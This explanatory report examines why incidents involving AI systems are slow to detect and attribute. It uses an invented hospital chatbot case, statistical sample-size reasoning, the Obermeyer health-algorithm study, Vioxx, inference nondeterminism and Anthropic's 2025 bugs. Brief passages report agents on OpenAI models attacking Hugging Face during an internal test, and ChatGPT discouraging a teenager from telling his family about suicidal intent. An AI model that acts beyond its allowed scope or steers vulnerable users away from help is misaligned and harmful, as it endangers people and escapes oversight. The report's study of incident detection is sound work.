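# Why incidents involving AI systems may take longer to detect and attribute

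## What an AI incident is and how delay is measured

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or failure of an artificial intelligence system directly or indirectly leads to harm. For example, a driverless car hits a cyclist, or a hiring program discards the applications of qualified women. Some time passes before anyone notices a problem, and usually more passes before anyone can tell which system caused it, why, and who is responsible. Whether these delays are longer for AI than for other technology is an open question, partly because people measure them from different starting points and to different endpoints.

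### Four moments and the time between them

In an invented example, a hospital gives its nurses a chatbot that answers questions about medicines. The hospital buys the chatbot from a software firm, which rents the underlying language model from a large AI company. In March the firm rewrites the chatbot's standing instructions and accidentally drops a line about patients with weak kidneys, who need smaller doses of many drugs. After that, the chatbot sometimes recommends the full adult dose for these patients.

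| Date | What happens | Moment | Days since onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | The firm drops the line | Onset | 0 |
| 10 March | A nurse follows a wrong answer and a patient gets worse; the ward blames the disease | First harm | 7 |
| 24 March | A pharmacist notices three patients on too much of the same drug | Detection | 21 |
| 27 March | Nurses tell her that the doses came from the chatbot | Attribution: AI was involved | 24 |
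| 2 April | The firm works out which version of the chatbot gave the answers | Attribution: which system, and whose | 30 |
| 28 April | The firm finds the missing line | Attribution: cause | 56 |
| 12 May | The hospital tells the patients and the regulator | Disclosure | 70 |
| April, a year later | The insurers agree on who pays | Attribution: who is answerable | about 400 |

Onset is when the harmful behaviour or fault begins. Detection is when someone recognises that something is wrong, even if nobody yet suspects a computer. Attribution means establishing whether an AI system was involved, which one and whose it was, what caused its behaviour, and who is accountable. Disclosure is when those who know tell outsiders, such as patients, a regulator or the public.

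The detection delay, from onset to detection, is 21 days here. The attribution delay runs from detection until a given question is answered, so it is 3 days if the question is whether AI was involved and 35 days if it is what went wrong. The disclosure delay, from the discovery of the missing line to disclosure, is 14 days. Other intervals are also useful. For 56 days after onset, nobody knew what to repair. Legal deadlines mostly concern the time from detection to disclosure, 49 days in this case, because they start when a company becomes aware of an incident. An outsider can often reconstruct only the time from onset to disclosure, which is 70 days here.

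The measured delay also depends on whose detection is counted. The pharmacist knew on 24 March, the software firm found out some days later, and the AI company that supplied the model may not have heard until May.

Measures of detection delay can start and stop at very different points. *AIR* (2026), a paper on a system that catches and contains mistakes while an AI program is still working on a task, reports a "check time", which starts when a safety rule fires and stops when the system concludes that an incident has occurred. Security firms publish dwell time, the number of days an intruder is present in a computer system before detection. *AIR* notes that the two are not comparable. Dwell time covers a whole breach and often runs to days or months, while check time covers one step of one task.

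### What the systems do and what records they leave

How soon the hospital gets its answers depends on what records exist, which depends on how the technology works. A language model is a large set of numbers, called weights, which a company fixes during training. When the model is used, software splits the input text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats this until the answer is complete. The pick is usually partly random, so the same model can answer the same question with the right dose at nine o'clock and the wrong one at ten, which engineers call nondeterminism.

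The model's input includes the nurse's question, the software firm's standing instructions and perhaps some pages from the hospital's drug manual. Filters may then screen the answer. A change to the weights, the instructions, the filters or the software that runs the model can alter the output. Any such change counts as a model update, even if the weights stay the same, as they did in the invented case.

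An agent is an AI system that takes actions over many steps through software tools. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a model combined with an execution loop and tools such as a web browser, a messaging service or a place to run code. The model's output names an action, the surrounding software carries it out and adds the result to the model's input, and the model produces the next step. If the hospital had bought an agent, the agent might have entered the dose in the prescribing system with no nurse in between.

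A log is a time-stamped record that software writes as it runs. Chocron and colleagues assume that the company hosting a model keeps, for a limited period, the input and output of every call, the time, a session number and the customer's account. This log doesn't include the agent's actions in the outside world or anything the customer's software did to the text before sending it to the model. Whoever is on the receiving end of the agent's actions has a record of those actions, the source addresses and the network traffic, but no link to an account. Neither side can connect the behaviour to a customer from its own records alone.

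A transcript is the stored record of a model's inputs, outputs and actions in one run. It doesn't show why a wrong number came out more probable than the right one, and investigators often need other records to find out. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) recommend that organisations preserve their design changes after release, documented safeguards and approval decisions alongside the technical logs. The transcript of 10 March contains the bad dose, but an investigator has to compare the instructions of 2 March with those of 3 March to find that a line had gone missing, which requires the firm to have kept both.

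### Why attribution has no single date

Investigators can know that an AI system was involved in an incident without knowing whose it was. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, disclosed a security breach and stated that an autonomous agent had carried out the attack from end to end. On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that the agents ran on two of its own models and had acted in unanticipated ways during an internal test (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). The breach was therefore disclosed five days before it was publicly attributed to OpenAI's models, but that gap doesn't show what either company knew on a given date. According to Chocron and colleagues, Hugging Face had no standard way to identify OpenAI from the attack traffic, and the source became clear only when the two companies' separate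 investigations connected.

"Whose" is ambiguous. Under Article 3 of the European Union's AI Act, the provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and supplies it under their own name. The deployer is whoever uses it under their own authority, unless the use is personal and non-professional. So the hospital is the chatbot's deployer, the software firm is the chatbot's provider, and the AI company is the provider of the model inside it. The AI Incident Database, a public archive of alleged AI harms, uses "deployer" more loosely. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) cites an entry that lists the hackers who exploited one of Meta's AI systems as deployers alongside Meta.

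An incident can have several layers of causes, and an investigation can stop at any of them. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts causes into system factors (design and development choices), contextual factors (such as the tools and web pages an agent can reach) and cognitive errors (such as misreading a request). The cognitive error is closest to the harm, but it results from the other two. In the hospital example, investigators can establish within days that the chatbot ignored the patient's kidneys. Finding the missing line takes a month, and learning why nobody at the firm tested the new instructions could take longer.

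Even a complete account of the cause doesn't settle who is responsible. The hospital and the firm could agree on every fact by 28 April and still argue for a year about whether the nurse should have checked the dose. Carro (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, calls identifying the cause a critical first step towards liability and studied how ordinary people do it. Participants judged the developer highly causal despite its distance from the outcome, and this reduced the share of causality they assigned to the human user but not the share they assigned to the AI. A court may judge differently. When several agents trigger one another's actions, responsibility spreads across owners, users and designers "in ways that resist clean attribution" (*Agents of Chaos*, 2026).

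### What counts as an incident

The definition in the opening paragraph is a shortened version of the one used by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) lists four kinds of harm that the definition covers: harm to people's health, to the running of critical infrastructure, to legal rights, and to property, communities or the environment. The OECD classifies near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not, as "AI hazards" rather than incidents, along with any other circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident.

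The AI Incident Database records alleged harm and also "near harm". The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) limits near harm to cases where something outside the system prevented the damage. The AI Act is much narrower. It defines only a "serious incident", which is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) acknowledges that the Act does not define "incident" on its own.

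Small changes to the hospital case affect which of the three definitions it meets. If the pharmacist stops the drug before the patient takes it, the event is a hazard under the OECD's definition, an incident for the database, and not a serious incident under the AI Act. If the chatbot's own filter had blocked the number, the database's editors would normally exclude the event too, because a built-in safeguard had worked. If the patient feels sick for an afternoon and recovers, the event meets the OECD's definition but almost certainly not the Act's, whereas a longer stay in hospital would count as serious under the Commission's draft. The nurse's part in the event does not take it outside the Act, because the draft accepts indirect causes. One of the draft's examples is a system that misreads a scan and so leads a physician to the wrong diagnosis.

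The definitions also differ on misuse and scattered harm. The OECD counts harm from uses the maker never intended, and the database includes deliberate abuse, while the Commission's draft would limit causation to the intended purpose and reasonably foreseeable misuse. Perset and Aranda chose the words "series of events" so that many small incidents could add up to a serious one. The database's editors, however, classify a study that finds a pattern of harm without identifiable cases as an "issue" rather than an incident. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the Hugging Face breach was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be.

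*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reports that no consensus definition of an AI incident had emerged by July 2025. Its own definition covers both harm and near misses. The choice of definition affects measured delay. Near misses are often faults that someone caught quickly, so a collection that excludes them will tend to make detection look slower than it is. Collections are also biased in the other direction, because an event enters them as an AI incident only after someone has worked out that AI was involved. If the pharmacist had put the three doses down to tired nurses, the hospital would have filed the case as an ordinary medication error, and a delay that never ended would be missing from the average.

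### Where to start the clock

In the invented case, the detection delay is 21 days from the fault and 14 from the first harm, but the gap between the two figures can be much wider. Suppose no kidney patient needs the drug until the following January, a nurse follows a wrong answer on 10 January, and the pharmacist notices on 24 January. The delay is then 327 days from the fault but still 14 from the first harm. The larger number measures how long a fault can lie dormant, and the smaller one measures how fast the hospital reacts once harm has occurred. A comparison between AI and another technology is misleading if it counts from the fault for one and from the first harm for the other.

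Delay is even harder to measure when a failure recurs. Suppose the firm restores the line in April, loses it again in September, and the pharmacist catches the second loss within a day. If the losses count as two incidents, the average detection delay is 11 days, but if they count as one, the delay is 21 days and doesn't reflect the faster second detection. The open problems listed by Sidhu and colleagues include when a single incident begins and ends, and whether repeats of the same failure are one incident or many.

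Existing practice doesn't settle when an incident starts. Editors of the AI Incident Database date an entry by the harmful event or the first harm, with later dates as a fallback, and don't consider when the fault arose. The European Commission's reporting template has separate fields for start, end and detection, but Sidhu and colleagues found no formal definition of any of them. Sometimes the date can't be determined. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) could not say precisely when the faulty components entered the process, or when the harm ended, since many of the children had gone into foster care.

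### Three explanations for delay

One explanation is that some features of AI systems make incidents hard to notice and their causes hard to identify, such as harm spread thinly over many people, behaviour that varies from run to run, and several companies behind one product. Another is that AI incidents resemble ordinary security breaches, and any long delays come from immature monitoring. A third is that delay depends more on who monitors the systems and who must report incidents than on the technology.

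Few authors hold only one of these views. Paeth and colleagues describe harms that may be unobservable in any individual case and evidence that is permanently lost, which fits the idea that AI is different, but they also note that similar uncertainty has not stopped incident reporting in aviation or cybersecurity. Chocron and colleagues base their paper on the difference between what a victim sees and what a model's host has on record. They concede that human attackers create the same difficulty, and they propose an institutional remedy in which an authorised body can ask the host to search its logs.

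## The case that AI incidents are different: harm spread thinly over many people

In the invented hospital case, a pharmacist noticed the fault because three patients were on too much of the same drug. The argument that AI incidents are different starts with diffuse harm, which is spread in small amounts or low probabilities over many people, so that no single case, or even three, would reveal it. Each affected person suffers only a little, or suffers something that also happens to people who had no contact with an AI system.

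### Wrong answers that look like right ones

When ordinary software fails, it often crashes, stalls or returns an error code. Monitoring programs count these events and alert an engineer when the count rises. A chatbot that recommends the wrong drug dose triggers no alert, because it returns a fluent sentence at the usual speed and the server logs a successful request. Only someone who knows the right dose from another source can spot the mistake, and a nurse who already knew it would have had little reason to ask.

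The people affected often can't detect the harm either. A job applicant who hears nothing back can't tell whether the ranking program was faulty or the competition was strong. Paeth and colleagues point out that even a small probability of error in a popular chatbot can affect thousands of people. They also describe how YouTube's recommendation system allegedly showed more videos about election fraud to viewers who already doubted an election's legitimacy, though it is unclear whether any one viewer was harmed. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, gives the effects of AI companions on human relationships as another example of harm that rarely appears as individual incidents.

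To find such harm, someone has to compare rates between groups of people. For rare events, the groups have to be very large.

### How many people a comparison needs

Suppose that 10 people in every 100,000 go to hospital each month with a bad reaction to a medicine, and that a chatbot raises this to 11 among its users. An investigator compares a group of users with an equally large group of non-users. A standard formula gives the number of people needed in each group:

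n = (a + b)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

- p₁ is the monthly chance of harm without the chatbot, 0.00010, and p₂ is the chance with it, 0.00011.
- a is 1.96. It sets the 5% significance level: if the chatbot did nothing, chance alone would produce a difference this many standard deviations from zero, in either direction, only 5% of the time.
- b is 0.84. It is the extra margin that gives the investigator an 80% chance of passing the 5% test if the rise is real. Statisticians call this chance the power of the comparison.
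- The terms in square brackets measure how much the number of cases varies by luck, and the last term is the square of the rise.

With these numbers, n is about 7.85 × 0.00021 ÷ 0.0000000001, or 16.5 million people in each group. The investigator then expects 1,650 cases among non-users and 1,815 among users, an excess of 165. Chance alone typically moves the difference by about 59 in either direction. In a smaller study with a million people in each group, the expected counts are 100 and 110, and the probability of a significant result is only about 10%.

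The investigator can also wait for more cases. If each month brings independent evidence, observing one million people for 16.5 months yields the required 16.5 million person-months, so detection takes that long.

| Monthly rate per 100,000 | People needed in each group | Time needed with 1 million in each group | Extra people harmed by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 rises to 11 | 16.5 million | 16.5 months | 165 |
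| 10 rises to 12 | 4.3 million | 4.3 months | 86 |
| 10 rises to 15 | 785,000 | 24 days | 39 |
| 10 rises to 20 | 235,000 | 7 days | 24 |

Halving the size of the rise roughly quadruples the time needed to detect it. A hospital group with only 100,000 patients on each side of the comparison would need almost 14 years to detect the smallest rise in the table.

Now suppose the chatbot still causes one case per 100,000 users a month, but of a harm that otherwise never occurs. The investigator then needs no comparison group. The chance of at least one case among n users is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is 0.00001, and it reaches 95% at about 300,000 users. The chance of at least three cases reaches 95% at about 630,000 users. Although the chatbot causes this harm no more often than the earlier one, a doctor who sees something unheard of will ask what caused it, but probably won't ask about the eleventh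 bad reaction of the month.

Comparing real populations is harder than applying the formula. People who consult a medical chatbot may be sicker than people who don't, and that alone could produce a 10% difference in hospital admissions. Comparing the same population before and after the chatbot arrived avoids this problem and would take only about 8 million people if the investigator knew the old rate exactly. But a bad flu season can also change admissions by 10%, and once nearly everyone uses a system, few non-users remain for comparison.

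### A health algorithm that underrated sick patients

Many American health systems use commercial software to choose patients for programmes that offer extra nursing and appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product at a large academic hospital, using risk scores and medical records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of risk for its programme and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

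Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, 26.3% more than the 3.8 among white patients. The researchers then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the threshold were equally sick. This raised the Black share of patients automatically identified from 17.7% to 46.5%.

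The algorithm did not use race as an input. It predicted each patient's medical costs for the coming year, and the health system treated the result as a measure of need. But Black patients generated on average $1,801 less in costs per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, probably in part because they had poorer access to care. So even when the algorithm predicted costs accurately, it underestimated how sick Black patients were relative to white patients. An obvious check, comparing predictions with actual costs, would not have revealed this bias. In the top 5% of scores, actual costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients, so an engineer would have concluded that the software treated both groups alike.

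Human review didn't correct the ranking. Doctors had the final say on many enrolments, and 19.2% of the patients who entered the programme were Black, compared with 18.3% if patients with similar scores had been selected at random. A doctor sees one patient at a time, and a patient who is never offered extra care has no reason to suspect a ranking.

The oldest scores in the study were about six years old when it was published in October 2019. The harm had lasted at least that long, but the study doesn't say when the bias began. Outside researchers found the bias, which required the algorithm's inputs, its scores and data on the patients' later health. Outsiders seldom get all three. The disparity was large enough to detect without data on millions of people. When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on its own data for 3,695,943 patients and confirmed the result.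 The company could apparently have found the bias itself by comparing scores with illness by race, so the delay had more to do with what people checked than with the limits of statistics.

Diffuse harm can be severe for the people who suffer it. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal left families with heavy financial burdens, and the government eventually resigned. A family could see what had happened to it but could not tell from its own case that an algorithm was treating a whole group unfairly.

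### Signs of distress among ChatGPT users

Mental health crises among chatbot users are a more recent example. In March 2025, leaders of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, received a wave of puzzling emails from users who said that the chatbot understood them as no person ever had. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes these emails as one of the first signs of a problem. The company's investigators were searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but were not yet searching conversations for psychological distress. Reporters later found nearly 50 people who had suffered mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died.

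Seven months after the emails, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that about 0.07% of users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Another 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot, with some overlap between the groups. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, so 0.07% was about 560,000 people and 0.15% was about 1.2 million.

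These figures include signs of distress from any cause. OpenAI notes that mental illness exists in every population, but it published no matching rate for people who don't use ChatGPT, so nobody can tell whether 0.07% is higher than it would otherwise have been. Some of the flagged users were probably well, because the company accepts false positives to catch more real cases. In medical screening, for example, if a condition affects 1 person in 10,000, a test that is right 99% of the time will flag about 100 healthy people for every sick one. OpenAI also warns that later measurements may not be comparable because its methods will change. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), published in February, reported more than 900 million weekly users but gave no new rates.

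Psychiatrists have instead started with patients known to be ill. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the notes of 215,712 people who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee between December 2022 and April 2026. They looked for AI-related words in the records of patients with a psychotic disorder, then read the matching notes. They found 28 patients, or 0.013% of the 215,712, whose chatbot use had apparently worsened their psychosis. Seventeen of them were having their first psychotic episode.

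The similarity that Bergson and colleagues report between their estimate and OpenAI's figures means little. Their estimate is a share of psychiatric patients over more than three years, while OpenAI reported a share of users in one week and a share of messages. The hospital search also depends on clinicians asking about chatbots and writing down the answers. A Danish team faced the same limit when it searched more than ten million notes on nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty misspellings, as PsyPost reports. One of the researchers, Søren Dinesen Østergaard, told Neuroscience News that they were seeing only "the tip of the iceberg", and that the study did not establish cause.

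### Vioxx and the objection from drug safety

The same arithmetic applies to drugs, pollutants and financial products, which also do small amounts of harm to many people. Regulators have often recognised that harm late, so a sceptic can fairly ask what makes AI different.

The painkiller rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx, is a well-studied example. It went on sale in May 1999, and more than 80 million people took it before Merck withdrew it in September 2004. A trial published around the time of withdrawal found 16 extra heart attacks or strokes per 1,000 patients. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (2026) calculates that this rate could mean 1.3 million extra events worldwide. The true number may be lower, because the calculation applies the trial's rate even to people who took the drug only briefly.

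Drug regulators rely heavily on doctors and patients to report suspected side effects. According to the same study, more than 90% of serious reactions go unreported, and such reporting systems are poor at detecting events that are already common. Heart attacks are common, especially among older people with arthritis, so a doctor treating a heart attack had little reason to blame a painkiller.

Yet the first strong evidence against Vioxx came early, 13 months after its launch. In June 2000, the American drug regulator received the results of a trial of 8,076 patients that compared Vioxx with naproxen, an older painkiller. Heart attacks occurred in 0.5% of the Vioxx group and 0.1% of the naproxen group, according to *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* By the formula above, detecting a difference of that size takes about 2,900 people per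 group, and the trial had about 4,000. But it had no placebo group. *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors* (2022) recounts that the researchers suggested naproxen protected the heart, which would produce the same gap without any harm from Vioxx. The label gained a warning in April 2002, and Vioxx was withdrawn more than two years later. The argument over what caused the gap lasted most of the four years after the results arrived.

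Hospital records might have revealed the problem even sooner. *The Tell-Tale Heart* (2007), a study of two Boston hospitals, found that the rate of heart attack admissions was unusually high by January 2000, eight months after Vioxx's launch. Admissions were 18.5% higher while Vioxx and a similar drug, celecoxib, were both on the market, and the excess disappeared within a month of Vioxx's withdrawal. But the researchers did the study in hindsight, knowing which drug and which illness to examine. The January 2000 figure was two standard deviations above normal, which chance alone would produce about once every 44 months. Monitoring hundreds of illnesses at that threshold would have produced several false alarms every month.

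The case of the painkiller Vioxx weakens the claim that diffuse harm makes AI incidents different. Vioxx harmed people for more than five years despite prior clinical trials, a dedicated regulator and a reporting system. Most AI products have no equivalent safeguards, so some of the delay in finding AI harm may come from their absence.

### What interaction records can show

A chatbot company can also store every question and answer, whereas a drug company like Merck doesn't know who took a pill last night or what happened next. Those records ought to make some AI harms easier to find than drug harms.

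For harm that appears in the conversation itself, the advantage is large. Suppose OpenAI wanted to know whether a new version of ChatGPT raised the weekly share of users with signs of psychosis or mania by a tenth, from 0.07% to 0.077%. The formula gives about 2.4 million users per version, so both groups together would be 0.6% of its weekly users in 2025. Assigning users to versions at random would also remove the problem that users and non-users differ. OpenAI already ran comparisons of this kind. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, it gave candidate versions of its model to some users in spring 2025, and one version stood out because people preferred its answers and came back more often. To measure distress in the same test, OpenAI would have needed to decide to look for it and to have a reliable way of detecting it.

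Records can also help with a single case. Suicide has a background rate, so one more death doesn't stand out in the statistics. But when Adam Raine, a California teenager, died by suicide in April 2025, he left a record of conversations in which ChatGPT had discouraged him from telling his family about his intentions. His parents sued in August. It is for the court to decide how far the chatbot caused his death, but the conversations were enough to raise the question without a comparison across millions of users.

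The records show much less about what happens away from the screen. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (2026), an article on chatbot safety, describes users who drift towards delusion over days or weeks, and others who lose sleep or withdraw from people even though nothing overtly unsafe appears in the chat. If a user stops writing, the log doesn't show whether they recovered, were admitted to hospital or switched to a rival product. Many people harmed by AI, such as the patients in Obermeyer's study, never used the system themselves. In that study, the risk algorithm's scores alone could not have exposed its bias.

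Doctors see the patient but often not the conversation, and some patients who admit to using a chatbot don't disclose what they told it, according to the literature review *The Parallel Consultation* (2026). Even when harm does appear in a chat log, someone has to read the log. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with millions of messages.

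Joining the two kinds of record would help, but the result can depend on which records are used. In *Annotation analysis for testing drug safety signals using unstructured clinical notes* (2012), researchers looked for the Vioxx risk in both the doctors' notes and the standard diagnosis codes in the same patients' files. In the notes, the odds of a heart attack were 2.06 times as high for patients whose notes mentioned the drug, a clear result. In the diagnosis codes, the ratio was 1.52, with a margin of error that included no effect. For chatbots, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), and Stanford plan to compare mentally ill patients' chat logs with their medical histories and treatment records, according to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*.

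## The case that AI incidents are different: behaviour that varies and models that change

A stored conversation can show exactly what a chatbot wrote. To find out why, engineers usually try to reproduce the failure, then change one condition at a time until it stops. This can fail with a language model because the same question may get a different answer the next time, or the company may have changed the model before anyone investigates. On this argument, attribution takes longer because investigators can't reliably reproduce the failure. Detection may take longer too, since a single bad answer among many good ones looks like bad luck.

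### Why the same question gets different answers

Some of the variation is deliberate, because the software normally picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities. Suppose the hospital's chatbot is about to state the dose, and the model gives the reduced dose a probability of 99% and the full dose 1%. About one in a hundred nurses who ask this question will then get the wrong dose. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the software favours the likely tokens. At temperature zero it always picks the most probable token, so every nurse should get the reduced dose.

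In practice, answers vary even at temperature zero, because the probabilities themselves shift slightly between runs. A large language model performs billions of additions for every token, and computers round each result to a limited number of digits, so the order of the additions matters. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits and adds 1000, 4, 4 and 4 from left to right gets 1000, because each addition gives 1004, which rounds back to 1000. If it adds the numbers in pairs, it gets 1000 and 8, and the total of 1008 rounds to 1010.

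The order depends on how busy the server is. To save time, a server processes several users' requests together in a batch. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a chip with two processing units. When one request arrives alone, the chip splits each sum between the units, as in the paired addition above. When four requests arrive together, both units have enough to do, so each takes whole sums and works from left to right. The arithmetic behind a nurse's answer therefore depends on how many other people are using the server at that moment, but not on what they ask.

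Most of these rounding differences change nothing the user can see. They matter when two tokens are almost equally probable and a tiny shift reverses their order, because the model then continues from a different text. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, ran the same requests one at a time and then on a busy server. Often the first several hundred tokens matched, but after the first mismatch most answers quickly diverged.

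### A thousand answers about Richard Feynman

The standard demonstration is in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published in September 2025. The company gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. The most common answer appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's place of birth, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Both are correct, but a model's answers could split in the same way between a right and a wrong dose if the two were almost equally likely.

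The company then rewrote the kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on the chip, so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With the new kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 answers took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds with an improved version.

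Other engineers soon reduced that slowdown. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported a slowdown of about 34% for SGLang, a widely used program for running models, against 61.5% for the original fix. But Gond and colleagues found that when just one of eleven simultaneous requests needed a reproducible answer, SGLang still slowed all eleven, and output fell from 931 tokens a second to about 415. They thought this might explain why companies used deterministic settings mainly for debugging and verification. Later in 2026, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a Chinese laboratory's report on its own model, described batch-independent kernels with minimal overhead. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, reduced the time per token to between 1.04 and 1.17 times that of standard software. They also found that without such a fix, a change in server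 load alone altered the model's answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems.

Deterministic settings don't always make results reproducible. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested those of SGLang and its main rival, vLLM, with two kinds of kernel each. Three of the four combinations reproduced every result on a Llama model, but all four produced mismatches in every kind of test on Google's Gemma3-4B. Results changed with batch size, and also when the server reused stored work from an earlier request or split a long prompt into pieces of a different size. An investigator may therefore need to know the server's recent history as well as its load.

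So fixing the rounding problem mostly takes money and engineering effort. Companies choose to keep random sampling, which makes failures harder to reproduce than rounding does.

### How many reruns a rare failure needs

Suppose the chatbot gives the full dose in 1% of its answers to a particular question, so p is 0.01. The earlier formula for the chance of at least one case, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, also gives the number of reruns the firm needs for a 95% chance of seeing one bad answer:

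n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p) = 299 reruns.

Now suppose that the AI company replaced the underlying model in April, and that the new model gives the full dose in 0.2% of answers. The firm reruns the question 299 times on the new model. The chance that every answer is correct is 0.998²⁹⁹, or about 55%, and in that case the firm may conclude that the chatbot was never at fault. But the old model gave the wrong dose in 1% of answers, and if nurses ask the new one this question 10,000 times a month, they will still get about 20 wrong doses.

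| Failure rate | Reruns for a 95% chance of seeing it once | Chance that 299 reruns show it |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 299 | 95% |
| 0.2% | 1,497 | 45% |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 3% |

A failure on the new model would tell the firm only about that model. To show that the update reduced the failure rate from 1% to 0.2%, the firm would need about 1,460 runs of each version, by the formula used earlier for comparing groups of people. That is impossible if nobody can run the old version any more.

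The calculation also assumes that each rerun is independent, which may not be true at temperature zero. When an engineer tests on an otherwise idle server, the batch size is always one, so the additions happen in the same order every time and 299 reruns provide no more information than one. The engineer could therefore miss a failure that occurs only when the server is busy.

An investigator can rerun a chatbot a few hundred times in minutes. But an agent's run may last for hours and depend on web pages, files and other people's replies, which the investigator would have to restore to their earlier state before rerunning the agent.

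### What can change without the user knowing

A company can change the weights, instructions, filters or serving software behind a product name such as ChatGPT or Claude. It can also change the routing, which decides which server or model handles a request, and settings such as how long the model reasons before answering. The user still sees the same name and interface. In the hospital example, two companies make such changes, and the hospital may not hear about them from either company.

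When a company retires a version, outsiders can no longer run it, so they can't measure its failure rate, compare it with its successor, or test whether removing a suspected cause stops the failure. The company may have kept the weights, but it needs more than those to reproduce an answer exactly. Zhao and colleagues' method guarantees identical output only if the weights, sampling settings, hardware, software and division of the model among chips are all the same. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that changing the number or type of chips can noticeably change the answers. The effect was worst in reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, so an early rounding difference has more text in which to grow.

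### Anthropic's three faults in August and September 2025

In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began to complain that the answers had got worse. The cause was three unrelated faults that overlapped in time. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes them, based on the company's published postmortem.

| Fault | Models and dates | Effect |
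|---|---|---|
| Routing error | Sonnet 4, 5 August to 4 September | Some requests went to the wrong servers |
| Misconfigured servers | Opus 4 and 4.1, 25 to 28 August; Sonnet 4, 25 August to 2 September | Odd characters and broken code in answers |
| Compiler fault | Mainly Haiku 3.5, for almost two weeks from late August | Poorer choices of words more often than normal |

The compiler fault affected the sampling step. A compiler translates a program into instructions for a particular chip, and this one had a dormant error in how it handled the search for the most probable tokens.

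The routing error started small and grew from 29 August. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4. Anthropic opened an incident in the first week of September and had fixed the routing by 4 September, 30 days after the error began. Anthropic's status page, *Model output quality* (2025), first described the problem as two bugs, in a notice of 9 September. On 12 September, 38 days after the routing error, the oldest fault, began, the company announced that it had identified the root causes. It added another model, Opus 3, to the list of those affected the same day, so it was still working out which models were affected a week after the main repairs. It published the postmortem on 17 September.

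The company's tests missed the faults partly because Claude kept working and gave somewhat worse answers to some people, which at first looked like normal variation. Claude also runs on three kinds of chips, and each bug caused different symptoms on different kinds, which produced "a confusing mix of reports that didn't point to any single cause". Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and quality checks in more places, so the existing checks were evidently too coarse and too few. It also promised better tools for investigating users' complaints without invading their privacy, which suggests that its engineers had struggled to examine the failing conversations.

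A rough calculation shows how a standard test can miss this kind of damage. If a model without the fault has an 80% chance of answering each of 1,000 questions correctly, its score will typically vary by about 13 correct answers from one run to the next. A fault that ruins 1% of all answers lowers the score by only about 8, so the score still looks normal.

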